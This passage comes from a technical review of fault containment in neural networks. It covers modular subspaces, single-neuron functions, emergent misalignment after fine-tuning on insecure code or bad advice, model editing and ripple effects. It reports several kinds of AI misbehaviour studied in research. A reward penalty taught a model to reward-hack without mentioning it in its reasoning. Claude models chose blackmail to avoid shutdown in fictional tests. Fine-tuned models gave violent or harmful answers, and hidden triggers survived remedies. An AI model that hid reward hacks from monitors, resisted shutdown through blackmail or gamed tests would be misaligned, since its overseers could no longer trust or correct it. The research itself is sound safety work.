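Someone who knew the formulas could remove *a* alone by subtracting its share of the activations, which is (0.8 × 2, 0.6 × 2), or (1.6, 1.2). This leaves −0.6 and 0.8, from which the next layer computes *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. Removing *b* in the same way leaves *a* = 2 and *b* = 0. Together, the two removals show a double dissociation, but along directions rotated about 37 degrees from the neurons' axes. In a larger network, each function may occupy several such directions, which together form a subspace.

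Saha and colleagues searched for modules at three levels. At the first, they could only sort neurons into groups. At the second, they could also rotate the axes, as in the example. At the third, they could use any reversible linear map, within a limit on how unevenly it stretched different directions, so the subspaces no longer had to be at right angles. Each search produced one subspace for each task and a remainder. They then set one subspace to zero at every step while the network ran, and measured accuracy on both tasks. Their index of double dissociation is

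index = (smaller of the two intended losses) − (larger of the two unintended losses)

with negative results counted as zero. A perfect separation would score close to 1.

They applied this to small recurrent networks, which process an input in steps and feed their activations back in at the next step. Each network had 256 neurons and had learned eleven simple tasks. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to report the stronger of two stimuli. The table compares networks with two activation functions, softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) and tanh (an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1).

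| Activation function | Groups of neurons | Rotated subspaces | General linear subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Yang and colleagues concluded in 2019 that tanh networks of this kind lack modular structure. The zero in the first column is consistent with that, but the other two scores show that a module doesn't have to consist of particular neurons.

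In another experiment, ten tanh networks saw motion and colour together and had to judge whichever one a signal indicated. The intact networks scored 87.2% on both judgements. Removing the motion subspace reduced motion accuracy to 50.8%, about chance level, and colour accuracy to 83.6%. Removing the colour subspace reduced colour accuracy to 55.8% and motion accuracy to 84.6%. The smaller intended loss is 31.4 points and the larger unintended one is 3.6, so the index is about 0.28. Only general linear maps could separate the two functions, as groups of neurons and rotations both scored close to zero.

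A flexible enough map might create a division that the network doesn't have. To test this, Saha and colleagues tried random maps with the same amount of stretching, which scored below 0.001 on average, and maps fitted to shuffled answers, which scored 0.01. The method also failed to separate tasks that rely on the same computation. For example, no linear map scored above about 0.05 when the two tasks were comparing stimuli shown together and comparing them after a delay. This limits how much separation engineers can expect in a language model, where many abilities presumably share steps such as comparing quantities or keeping track of names.

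For language models, the evidence from subspaces is weaker. Saha and colleagues looked for separate subspaces for grammar and meaning in three models with up to 1.5 billion weights. They tested each subspace by searching it for sentences similar to a given one. In GPT-2 XL, sorting the numbers in a layer's output into groups didn't separate grammar from meaning. But with a general linear map, searching the meaning subspace returned only about a twentieth as many grammatical matches as searching the grammar subspace. They didn't test how the model behaved with either subspace removed.

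A network can contain information that it doesn't use. In the motion and colour networks, a single direction predicted the strength of the motion signal well, but removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a point.

### The jobs of individual neurons

For several years, many researchers doubted that single neurons in large networks had understandable functions. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Such cases led much of the field to study learned combinations of neurons instead. Several studies in 2026 have reopened the question.

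In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of neurons that controls verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The set had to pass two tests. If they fixed every other neuron at its average activation, the model should still give the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one (faithfulness). If they fixed the neurons in the set instead, that difference should disappear (completeness). A set of about 200 neurons passed both almost perfectly.

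Arora and colleagues needed roughly a hundred times as many components when they used the outputs of the feed-forward parts instead of the neurons inside them. They think this is because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages the model to align features with single neurons. This could also explain why Saha and colleagues found no separate groups in GPT-2 XL. They examined a layer's output, while Han's team examined the neurons inside the feed-forward parts.

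In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence from Inception. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, calls the essay's thesis a working hypothesis. Almost none of the neurons in Inception's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately.

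A neuron can have other roles besides its main one. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, describes a neuron for Colorado that occasionally has a different role connected with tornadoes. A fault in such a neuron would cause rare errors on a subject that engineers might not think to test.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A given neuron is therefore less likely to matter for a given token in a larger model, although many more neurons contribute to each token.

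*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) distinguishes what activates a neuron from what the neuron adds to the running sum. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" in response to unrelated prompts, including one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

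This makes neurons easier to understand than the cat-and-car example suggested, but it doesn't confine their faults to one subject. Damage to the "John" neuron could affect answers about both computer security and the Bible. Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, and that these neurons generally stood for related concepts. Spreading a fact across neurons helps a model tolerate the loss of one, but it also means that engineers can't remove a false fact by switching off a single neuron.

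### Why separate functions don't stop errors

Many neurons have one main job, and the neurons most important for one domain matter much less to others, so the premise that no part of a network does only one job is too strong. But containment requires more than specialisation, as the two-neuron network shows. Suppose a hardware fault raises *n*₁ from 1 to 2. The next layer then computes *a* = 2.8 and *b* = 0.4 instead of 2 and 1, so one wrong number has damaged both functions even though they are perfectly separable. To affect only function A, an error would have to change both activations, in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, which a fault in a single number can't do.

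A subspace describes where a network stores some information. The network has no built-in check on what is written to or read from it, whereas an operating system's memory protection blocks a stray write regardless of its cause. Engineers could add a check, but they would first have to find the subspace and know which values in it are correct.

Specialised neurons also depend on components that every task uses. In Han's models, the neurons for the four domains lie mostly in the same middle and late layers and add their results to the same running sum. A very large error from an arithmetic neuron would therefore cause the next normalisation step to shrink all the other numbers, including those that carry grammar. In models that have super weights, losing a single one can ruin every ability at once.

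Even a deliberately divided network usually has some shared part. In *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) built a network from two unconnected modules, one for each task. Both modules fed the same output layer, so a wrong value there could still affect both tasks. The benefit of separate modules also depended on training. When the initial weights were large, the divided network performed about as well as an ordinary one and organised its activations similarly.

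In Saha's experiments, both judgements also relied on what lay outside the motion and colour subspaces. Removing all of it lowered accuracy on both from about 87% to about 72%. A network can therefore contain two clearly separate functions and still have a large shared region where a fault would harm both.

Han's cross-domain loss of 2.5 points is an average over 1,490 ordered pairs of tasks, and the loss may be much larger for some pairs. Replacing the neurons for physical reasoning lowered accuracy in other domains by 4.1 points, which would mean about 41,000 more wrong answers in a million questions. An engineer who wanted to disable a faulty ability would need to know the largest loss across everything people use the model for, and the 46 tasks tested cover only a small part of those uses.

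Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation arises because it reduces interference during training. If the same neurons served every domain, an update that improved arithmetic could disturb grammar. Their experiments don't test this explanation. Even if it is right, the pressure to keep abilities apart comes from training on many kinds of text together. It may be much weaker during fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples, where damage to other abilities doesn't increase the loss.

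## How a narrow training mistake can change behaviour everywhere

Even when the hardware and code work correctly, a model can learn bad behaviour from mistakes in its training examples or rewards. Experiments since 2025 have found that training examples about one subject can also change the model's behaviour on subjects that never appeared in the training data.

### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with a security hole. For instance, the code might give every user of a computer full access to a file. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the assistant didn't mention the hole. Afterwards the model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues,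 Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity.

Control models fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of secure code did not become broadly misaligned. In another control, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the misalignment. What the examples imply about the assistant's reasons for writing the code also matters.

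Betley and colleagues had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude gibberish. GPT-4o's answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The eight questions exaggerate the problem because the team picked them after seeing which ones gave interesting results, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. Even so, the fault affected answers on many subjects while leaving most answers normal, so a brief check could easily miss it.

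*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that, of the several models Betley's team tried, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-weight coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Other researchers have since produced it by training models on bad medical, legal and financial advice. The effect can also come from examples that nobody wrote to be harmful. For *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers posted on the website Stack Overflow. Training on the answers that readers had voted down the most caused broad misalignment, and training on the most popular ones did too, to a lesser degree.

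### Why training can favour a broad change

A misplaced decimal point in a program affects only the computations that use that number. A learned fault can spread more widely, because training favours any weights that make the examples more likely, and many rules may fit the same examples. The 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code fit both the rule "write code with security holes" and the rule "harm the user", and nothing in them distinguishes between the two.

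A toy model shows how training can end up with the broader rule. Suppose we score a model's tendency to write insecure code as 3*s* + *c*, and its tendency to give bad medical advice as 3*s* + *m*. The weight *s* affects every subject, while *c* affects only code and *m* only medicine. All three start at zero, and fine-tuning has to raise the code score to 10. Training moves each weight in proportion to its effect on that score, so *s* moves three times as far as *c*. It stops at *s* = 3 and *c* = 1, since 3 × 3 + 1 = 10. This also raises the medical score to 9, although no training example mentioned medicine. Setting *c* to 10 and leaving *s* at zero would have produced the same code score without changing the medical one.

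The broad solution needs smaller changes to the weights, so training reaches it sooner. Something similar seems to happen in real models, where Soligo and colleagues found that the broad form of misalignment was easier to learn than the narrow form and more stable once learned. Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice while varying how the step size changed during training. Among runs that fitted the advice equally well, none behaved much better on other questions.

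The toy model also suggests why the security course makes a difference. A well-meaning assistant would supply insecure code to a teacher who asked for it, so training can make the examples more likely without changing *s*. The toy model does not show whether a real model contains anything like *s* before the bad training begins.

### A shared persona inside the model

Nadaf compares two explanations. In the inference account, the model already represents what kind of author is writing, because authors who are reckless about one subject tend to be reckless about others. The model treats bad examples as evidence about the author, and its updated estimate affects its behaviour on every subject. In the accumulation account, the model doesn't need such a representation in advance. Training changes weights that help with the narrow task, and some of those weights happen to affect other behaviour.

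Nadaf looked for a representation of the author in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary model with 14 billion weights. He gave the model the same text twice, once describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once as careful. Since the text was identical, any difference in the running sum had to come from the description. Nadaf repeated this for four subjects, including code and sport, and for each one kept the four directions in which the activations differed most. The resulting subspaces overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would. They also lay mostly outside the directions for writing style.

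Nadaf then tested whether this persona subspace causes misalignment. A model fine-tuned on bad advice in the usual way gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the model gave no misaligned answers to any of 83 questions. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Nadaf also added the persona directions to the activations of the original model, before any fine-tuning on bad advice. Adding larger amounts raised the rate from zero to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers remained coherent. Adding a random direction of the same length had no such effect.

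Blocking the same subspace in the weight updates barely changed the misalignment rate, which was 26.6% with the block and 26.7% without it. Nadaf did this by removing the component of each gradient that would have made the trained weights write directly into the subspace. Nadaf interprets the result to mean that training affects the subspace indirectly. For example, an update might change what a later block receives, and that block's existing weights might then write into the subspace. If so, engineers can't stop a narrow training mistake from spreading just by blocking updates that write directly into the subspace. However, the results for weight updates and activations aren't exactly comparable, because Nadaf trained fewer parts of the model in the weight-update experiments.

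Removing the subspace from the activations had a serious drawback, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. Its score for following the narrow lesson fell from 0.902 to zero. That doesn't matter when the lesson is bad advice, but it means the experiment didn't separate the narrow lesson from the broad change. Nadaf acknowledges that the removal may have taken away the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. The removal was also much less effective when Nadaf applied it only while an already misaligned model was answering, reducing misalignment by about a third.

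The evidence that the model infers from bad examples that their author is bad is weaker than the evidence that the subspace matters. Nadaf compared the first training step on insecure code with the first step on the same code labelled as educational. The unlabelled code pushed the model harder towards misaligned answers on 69% of the prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of the push that both versions shared. Harmless chat produced a stronger push than insecure code. After full training, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and those trained on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of what Betley's team had found. The evidence that the fault spreads through the subspace is convincing for this one model, but most of what moves the model within the subspace remains unexplained.

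Gradients in two larger models give further evidence that narrow and broad misbehaviour share a route. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) took models already misaligned by training on insecure code and collected their harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They computed the weight changes that training on those answers would cause, then did the same for each of Betley's 12,000 code examples. When an insecure example was compared with a secure one, both chosen at random, the insecure example's weight changes were closer to those from the harmful answers 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model. Guessing would give 50%, so the link was strong in the Mistral model and slight in the Qwen model.

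Reddy and colleagues note that filters that read the text of examples before training often miss those that weaken a model's safety, because they look harmless. In an earlier experiment that they cite, He and colleagues picked 100 harmless-looking examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. After a model was fine-tuned on them, attempts to make it break its safety rules succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples.

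### How common the effect is

Emergent misalignment doesn't occur reliably in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned twelve open models from four families, the largest with 671 billion weights, on insecure code and separately on secure code. They asked each model to complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what it would do if somebody betrayed its trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would "end the friendship" when it had been trained on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun when it had been trained on insecure code.

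Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned only if insecure code made it significantly worse than secure code did, which excludes damage that fine-tuning on any code would cause. They ran each comparison twice with different random settings. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion weights, showed the effect both times. Three other models showed it once. GPT-4o, which they tested separately, also showed it.

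Nadaf's model has only 14 billion weights, yet its rate reached 27.7%, probably because of its training data. It was trained on bad advice, while Nadaf's models trained on insecure code had low rates. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a similar contrast from Chua and colleagues, who found no misalignment in the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen3 after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42% after training on bad medical advice. Bad advice resembles the harmful answers in the tests more closely than insecure code does, so it is less surprising that training on it leads to such answers.

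More optimistically, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned. They saved copies of each model throughout the 40 training steps and identified the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, this copy came from step 8 and already had 93.3% of the final skill at writing insecure code. Across the seven runs that produced misalignment, the last such copy had an average of 93% of the final skill, with a minimum of 75%. They couldn't save copies of GPT-4o during training, but training it with much smaller steps removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

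Stopping training early is easy and works on many models, but somebody has to test each copy for the right kind of misbehaviour. A copy may still be slightly worse even if the difference isn't significant. Schreiber and Goldstein tested the early copy of Qwen3-235B with prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and it behaved much like the fully trained model. In that case, stopping early seems to have made the fault less visible without removing it.

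By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that in most of their runs, broad misalignment grew steadily as the model fitted the narrow examples better. The two results may be compatible, since a model can keep getting better at predicting its training examples after its score on a coding test has nearly peaked. The type of data probably also matters. A model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious, whereas giving reckless advice is itself a form of misalignment. This would explain why Nadaf couldn't separate the narrow and broad changes. It also fits Schreiber and Goldstein's results with bad medical advice, where early stopping avoided broad misalignment in only 67% of cases.

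### Misalignment and lost ability

A model that recommends a dangerous dose of a drug may have become indifferent to its users or lost some knowledge of pharmacology, and a single misalignment score can't show which. Betley's coherence requirement excludes confused text but not coherent answers that are mistaken. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Gupta and colleagues in which different judges and thresholds gave substantially different misalignment rates for the same answers.

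Domingues and colleagues set three conditions for emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning must increase the bad behaviour, the questions and the harmful content must both fall outside the subject of the training data, and the change must not come from lost ability. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination, dangerous content and false statements. For a model trained on insecure code, for example, they leave out questions about malware. They score the model before and after fine-tuning, and separately measure its general ability, coherence and refusal rate.

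The researchers applied the benchmark to eight open models and thirteen harmful training sets. For twelve of these sets, they also trained a control on the same questions with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, so the effect isn't a general result of fine-tuning or of provocative test questions. The controls can't rule out lost ability as the cause, because a model trained on wrong answers may lose knowledge that a model trained on right answers keeps. Separate ability tests check for this.

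Models that misbehaved at nearly the same overall rate could do so in very different ways. One might deceive users more often, while another might give more dangerous instructions. Domingues and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues' earlier observation that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice made directly harmful recommendations. An engineer who knows only the overall rate therefore doesn't know which outputs to guard against. Each model in the EMERGE study was trained only once on each dataset, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results show that a second run can differ.

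### A penalty that hid the fault

Developers can also make a mistake in the rewards. After learning from examples, a model often goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A model can sometimes get a high score by reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and engineers read it to check for shortcuts.

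Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty meant for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. A model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut, or by taking it without writing about it. Suppose a shortcut always earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, and the penalty for mentioning a shortcut is 0.5. A shortcut the model mentions then earns 0.5, less than an honest attempt, but one it doesn't mention still earns 1, so training favours taking shortcuts silently.

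Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives measurements from a small training run that was not part of any released model. Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features are a fair measure of the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number that the model didn't mention grew from about 11 to about 46. Someone who counted only the words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

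In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacks in the other run. Unlike emergent misalignment, the bug mainly made a fault harder to detect, by damaging the evidence that engineers would have used to find it.

Like Google, Anthropic has made this kind of mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses several incidents ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). It warns that misleading written reasoning may lead engineers to mistake bad behaviour for an honest error. If developers use that reasoning to train later models, those models may inherit the habit. Redwood adds that Anthropic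 did not rely much on written reasoning in its own risk report, which limits the harm to that assessment.

Written reasoning can also become less informative without any bug. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. For this reason, Lindsey's team at Anthropic now gives more attention to monitoring activations directly.

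### Why good behaviour often stays narrow

A few thousand bad examples can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, but a few thousand good ones often don't improve it as widely. Lindsey reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied one such case in *Teaching Claude Why*. In fictional tests, Anthropic had given Claude models a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut the model down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases, averaged over three tests. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant always behaved well, then tried other kinds of training data.

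| Training data | Size (tokens) | Unethical actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons given | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with reasons given | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training the model on the right action in near-copies of the test removed only about a third of the bad behaviour. Adding reasons for the action worked far better. The last row is the most surprising, because in those examples the model had no tools to act with and only advised a user who faced a dilemma. This training also did best on a broader audit. Training on scenarios like the test reduced bad behaviour on the test without improving audit results in other situations, so it can hide a fault from the test that engineers use to find it.

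The quality of the answers mattered as much as the subject. For the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to match Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the rate of unethical actions was 19%, close to its starting rate.

The researchers think the original problem was a gap in the safety training. Almost all of it was ordinary conversation, whereas the tests asked the model to act through software tools. In unfamiliar situations, the model may fall back on patterns from its earliest training, which included science fiction about dangerous machines. It misbehaved more often when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. Training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about AIs behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about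 blackmail.

Good training sometimes carries over to new situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training methods for ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the behaviour on a test the agents had not used and in longer simulated conversations.

Part of the apparent difference in how far good and bad training spread comes from the standards that researchers apply. They say that a bad lesson has spread if training on insecure code makes 6% of answers to unrelated questions harmful, but that a good lesson has failed to spread if safety training leaves 15% of actions in a test unethical, even though the other 85% are acceptable. Even an occasional fault can be serious, so a safe model has to behave well nearly everywhere. The tests also differ,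 since Betley's questions were mostly ordinary and Kutasov's scenarios were designed to provoke bad behaviour. No experiment described here measured good and bad lessons of equal size on the same questions, so it remains uncertain whether bad behaviour spreads more easily than good.

### What decides how far a lesson spreads

More varied training data seems to make a model apply a lesson more broadly, whether the lesson is good or bad. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding descriptions of software tools to their safety training reduced misbehaviour in the blackmail tests, even though the tools were useless for the training tasks. Nadaf kept the total amount of bad data fixed and spread it over four subjects instead of one. This moved the model further towards misaligned answers than the separate effects of the four subjects would predict, though the extra effect was small. In the models'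 actual answers, the rate of misalignment was 26.9% for four subjects and 15.4% on average for one, a difference that could be due to chance. Mixing a bad subject with other bad subjects therefore doesn't dilute its effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) similarly predicts that more varied reinforcement learning, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

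Fine-tuning also carries over more to questions that the model already represents similarly to the training questions. Zhang and colleagues compared activations for the training and test questions before fine-tuning. The more the activations overlapped, the more similarly fine-tuning changed them. Using only the activations for a test question, the team could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in how well models would later behave on it. Engineers might use this to decide which questions to test first, but at least half of the variation remains unexplained.

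Adding good examples from another subject may protect that subject without stopping the lesson from spreading to others. In the toy model, suppose training has to raise the code score to 10 while good medical examples hold the medical score at 0. Training now stops at about *s* = 1.6, *c* = 5.3 and *m* = −4.7, and the score for a third subject that also depends on 3*s* rises to about 4.7. Someone who tested only code and medicine would think the lesson had stayed narrow.

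Developers can also change what the examples imply, as the security-course control did. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction requesting the bad behaviour to each training example, so that the behaviour reflects the request and reveals little about the assistant's character. They remove the instruction once the model is in use. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Tan and colleagues used this method to cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, but suitable prompts could still bring much of the bad behaviour back. Nadaf and Domingues's team cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues, who found the same weakness in several common remedies. The models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained a particular trigger.

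## Repairing or removing one part of a trained model

A good repair changes one behaviour and leaves the rest alone, which is the opposite of what happens in emergent misalignment. The last premise of the argument against containment is that this is impossible in a trained model because different behaviours share weights. The most direct test of this premise is to try to change a single fact the model has learned.

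### How editors change a fact

Model editing alters selected weights in a trained model to change one fact or behaviour. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of making a model complete "The capital of Malaysia is" with "Singapore". Researchers often use false facts like this one because a model that gives the new answer can't have learned it before the edit.

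To edit a fact, a researcher first finds the layers that matter most for it. *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) describes causal tracing, in which the researcher swaps in activations from another prompt, as Han's team did with neurons, but one layer at a time. The largest effects on the answer often come from a few feed-forward parts in the middle of the network.

Editors treat *W*, the matrix that compresses each token's expanded list in a feed-forward part, as a store of keys and values. The key *k* is the expanded list that the model computes at the last word of the subject, here "Malaysia". The value is *Wk*, the list that the matrix adds to the running sum. The editor searches for a value *v* that makes the model answer "Singapore", and then has to change *W* so that it returns *v* for *k*.

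Many changes to *W* would do this. To choose one, the editor collects a large set of other keys whose values should stay the same, and minimises the error on the new fact plus *λ* times the disturbance to the protected keys, with both measured as sums of squares. The best change has an exact formula:

*Δ* = (*v* − *Wk*) *k*ᵀ (*λC*₀ + *kk*ᵀ)⁻¹

Here *v* − *Wk* is the required change in the value, *k*ᵀ is the key written as a row, *C*₀ is a matrix that summarises the protected keys, and ⁻¹ is the matrix inverse. Everything after the first bracket is a single row of numbers, so *Δ* is one column multiplied by one row, known as a rank-one change. It usually alters nearly every weight in the matrix slightly.

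A small example shows why the change affects other facts. Suppose keys and values have two numbers each, and *W* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). The key for Malaysia is (1, 0), so its value is (1, 3). The editor wants (5, 1) instead, so the value must change by (4, −2). If the protected keys are spread evenly in all directions and *λ* is very small, the formula gives a *Δ* with rows (4, 0) and (−2, 0). The table shows the effect on two other prompts. The last column shows the results when the editor requires the value for Portugal to stay exactly the same.

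| Prompt | Key | Value before | After the edit | After an edit that protects Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Malaysia is | (1, 0) | (1, 3) | (5, 1) | (5, 1) |
| The capital of Portugal is | (0.8, 0.6) | (2, 3) | (5.2, 1.4) | (2, 3) |
| Water freezes at | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (−3.3, 3.7) |

The key for Portugal points mostly in the same direction as the key for Malaysia, so Portugal's value moves by 80% of the intended change. The key for water is at right angles to Malaysia's, so its value doesn't move. Protecting Portugal's value requires a larger change to *W*, which disturbs the value for water.

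Real keys are much longer, with 6,400 numbers in GPT2-XL and 16,384 in GPT-J, but the usual procedure protects keys from about 44 million tokens of Wikipedia. If those keys point in every direction, no change to *W* can preserve the output for every key, so the formula can only keep the total disturbance small. Gupta and colleagues got similar results with a far smaller sample, about ten times as many keys as a key has numbers, which cuts the preparation for GPT-J from 36 hours to minutes.

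### Wanted and unwanted ripples

Researchers usually score an edit in three ways. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model prefers the new answer to the old one, and the paraphrase score measures the same thing for a reworded question. Locality, or the neighbourhood score, is the share of nearby facts that stay unchanged. Gupta and colleagues report one set of 1,000 single edits in which efficacy was 99.9%, the paraphrase score was 94.0% and locality was 65.6%, meaning that about a third of the nearby facts changed.

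Editing one fact in a model should also change its answers about some related facts. If an edit moves a footballer to a club in another league, the model should change its answer about which league the player is in, but not about the player's nationality. Researchers call all such knock-on changes, wanted or unwanted, ripple effects. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts the wanted and unwanted changes separately for five editing methods on GPT-J, a 2021 model with six billion weights.

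| Method | Facts that should follow, and did | Facts that should stay, but went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |
| Average | 62.5% | 64.7% |

On average, an edit was slightly more likely to break a fact that should have stayed the same than to update one that should have changed as a result. The tested facts were chosen for being close to the edited one, so the two-thirds figure can't be applied to everything a model knows. AlphaEdit's result is the most surprising, since that method allows only changes that have no effect on a set of protected keys. Protecting a broad sample of keys evidently does little to preserve the facts closest to the edit.

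The way editors choose the key probably explains part of this. Attention never uses later words, so if two prompts begin with the same player's name, the model computes the same key at that name whether the prompt goes on to ask about the club or the nationality. Any change to *W* therefore gives both questions the same value at that point. Whether the nationality also changes depends on how the later layers use the new value.

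The study proves that changing the value for one key by a given amount, while leaving the value for a similar but not identical key exactly as it was, requires a change to the matrix at least 1/√(1 − *d*²) times as large as it would be without the second key. Here *d* is the cosine similarity of the two keys, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The minimum is 1.67 times for Malaysia and Portugal, where *d* = 0.8, and about seven times at *d* = 0.99. A larger change has more effect on everything else that uses the matrix.

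Closeness can also help, because facts that should change with the edit did so more often when their keys were moderately close to the edited one. They did so less often when the keys were very close and the facts needed different new answers. It is therefore hard to suppress unwanted ripples without also suppressing wanted ones, so Huang, Liu and colleagues choose the new values for a fact and its dependants together. Their program makes an edit only if the planned values would produce the right answers. On a standard test of ripple effects, this improved the scores for both wanted and unwanted ripples by at least 7.0%. Skipping an edit resembles the behaviour of a fail-stop component, because the model keeps its old fault but doesn't gain new ones.

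### Predicting which facts an edit will disturb

An engineer who knew in advance which facts an edit would disturb could protect them, or at least test them afterwards. Baser and colleagues propose a simple predictor called CLaRE. They run the model on a prompt for each fact, stopping at the last of the important layers, and save the activations at the last word of the subject. They then compute the cosine similarity between the saved activations for two facts. The higher the similarity, the more an edit to one fact should disturb the other.

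They collected 11,427 facts and tested the predictor, CLaRE, on 1,000 pairs for each of three models, the newest being Llama 3 with eight billion weights. They edited one fact in each pair and measured how much the model's scores for the other changed. They computed a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of disturbance matches the real order and 0 if the two are unrelated. Across five editing methods and two ways of measuring the disturbance, CLaRE's correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.92. An earlier method that compares gradients had correlations of 0.31 to 0.69 on the same pairs, took 2.7 times as long and used 2.9 times as much memory.

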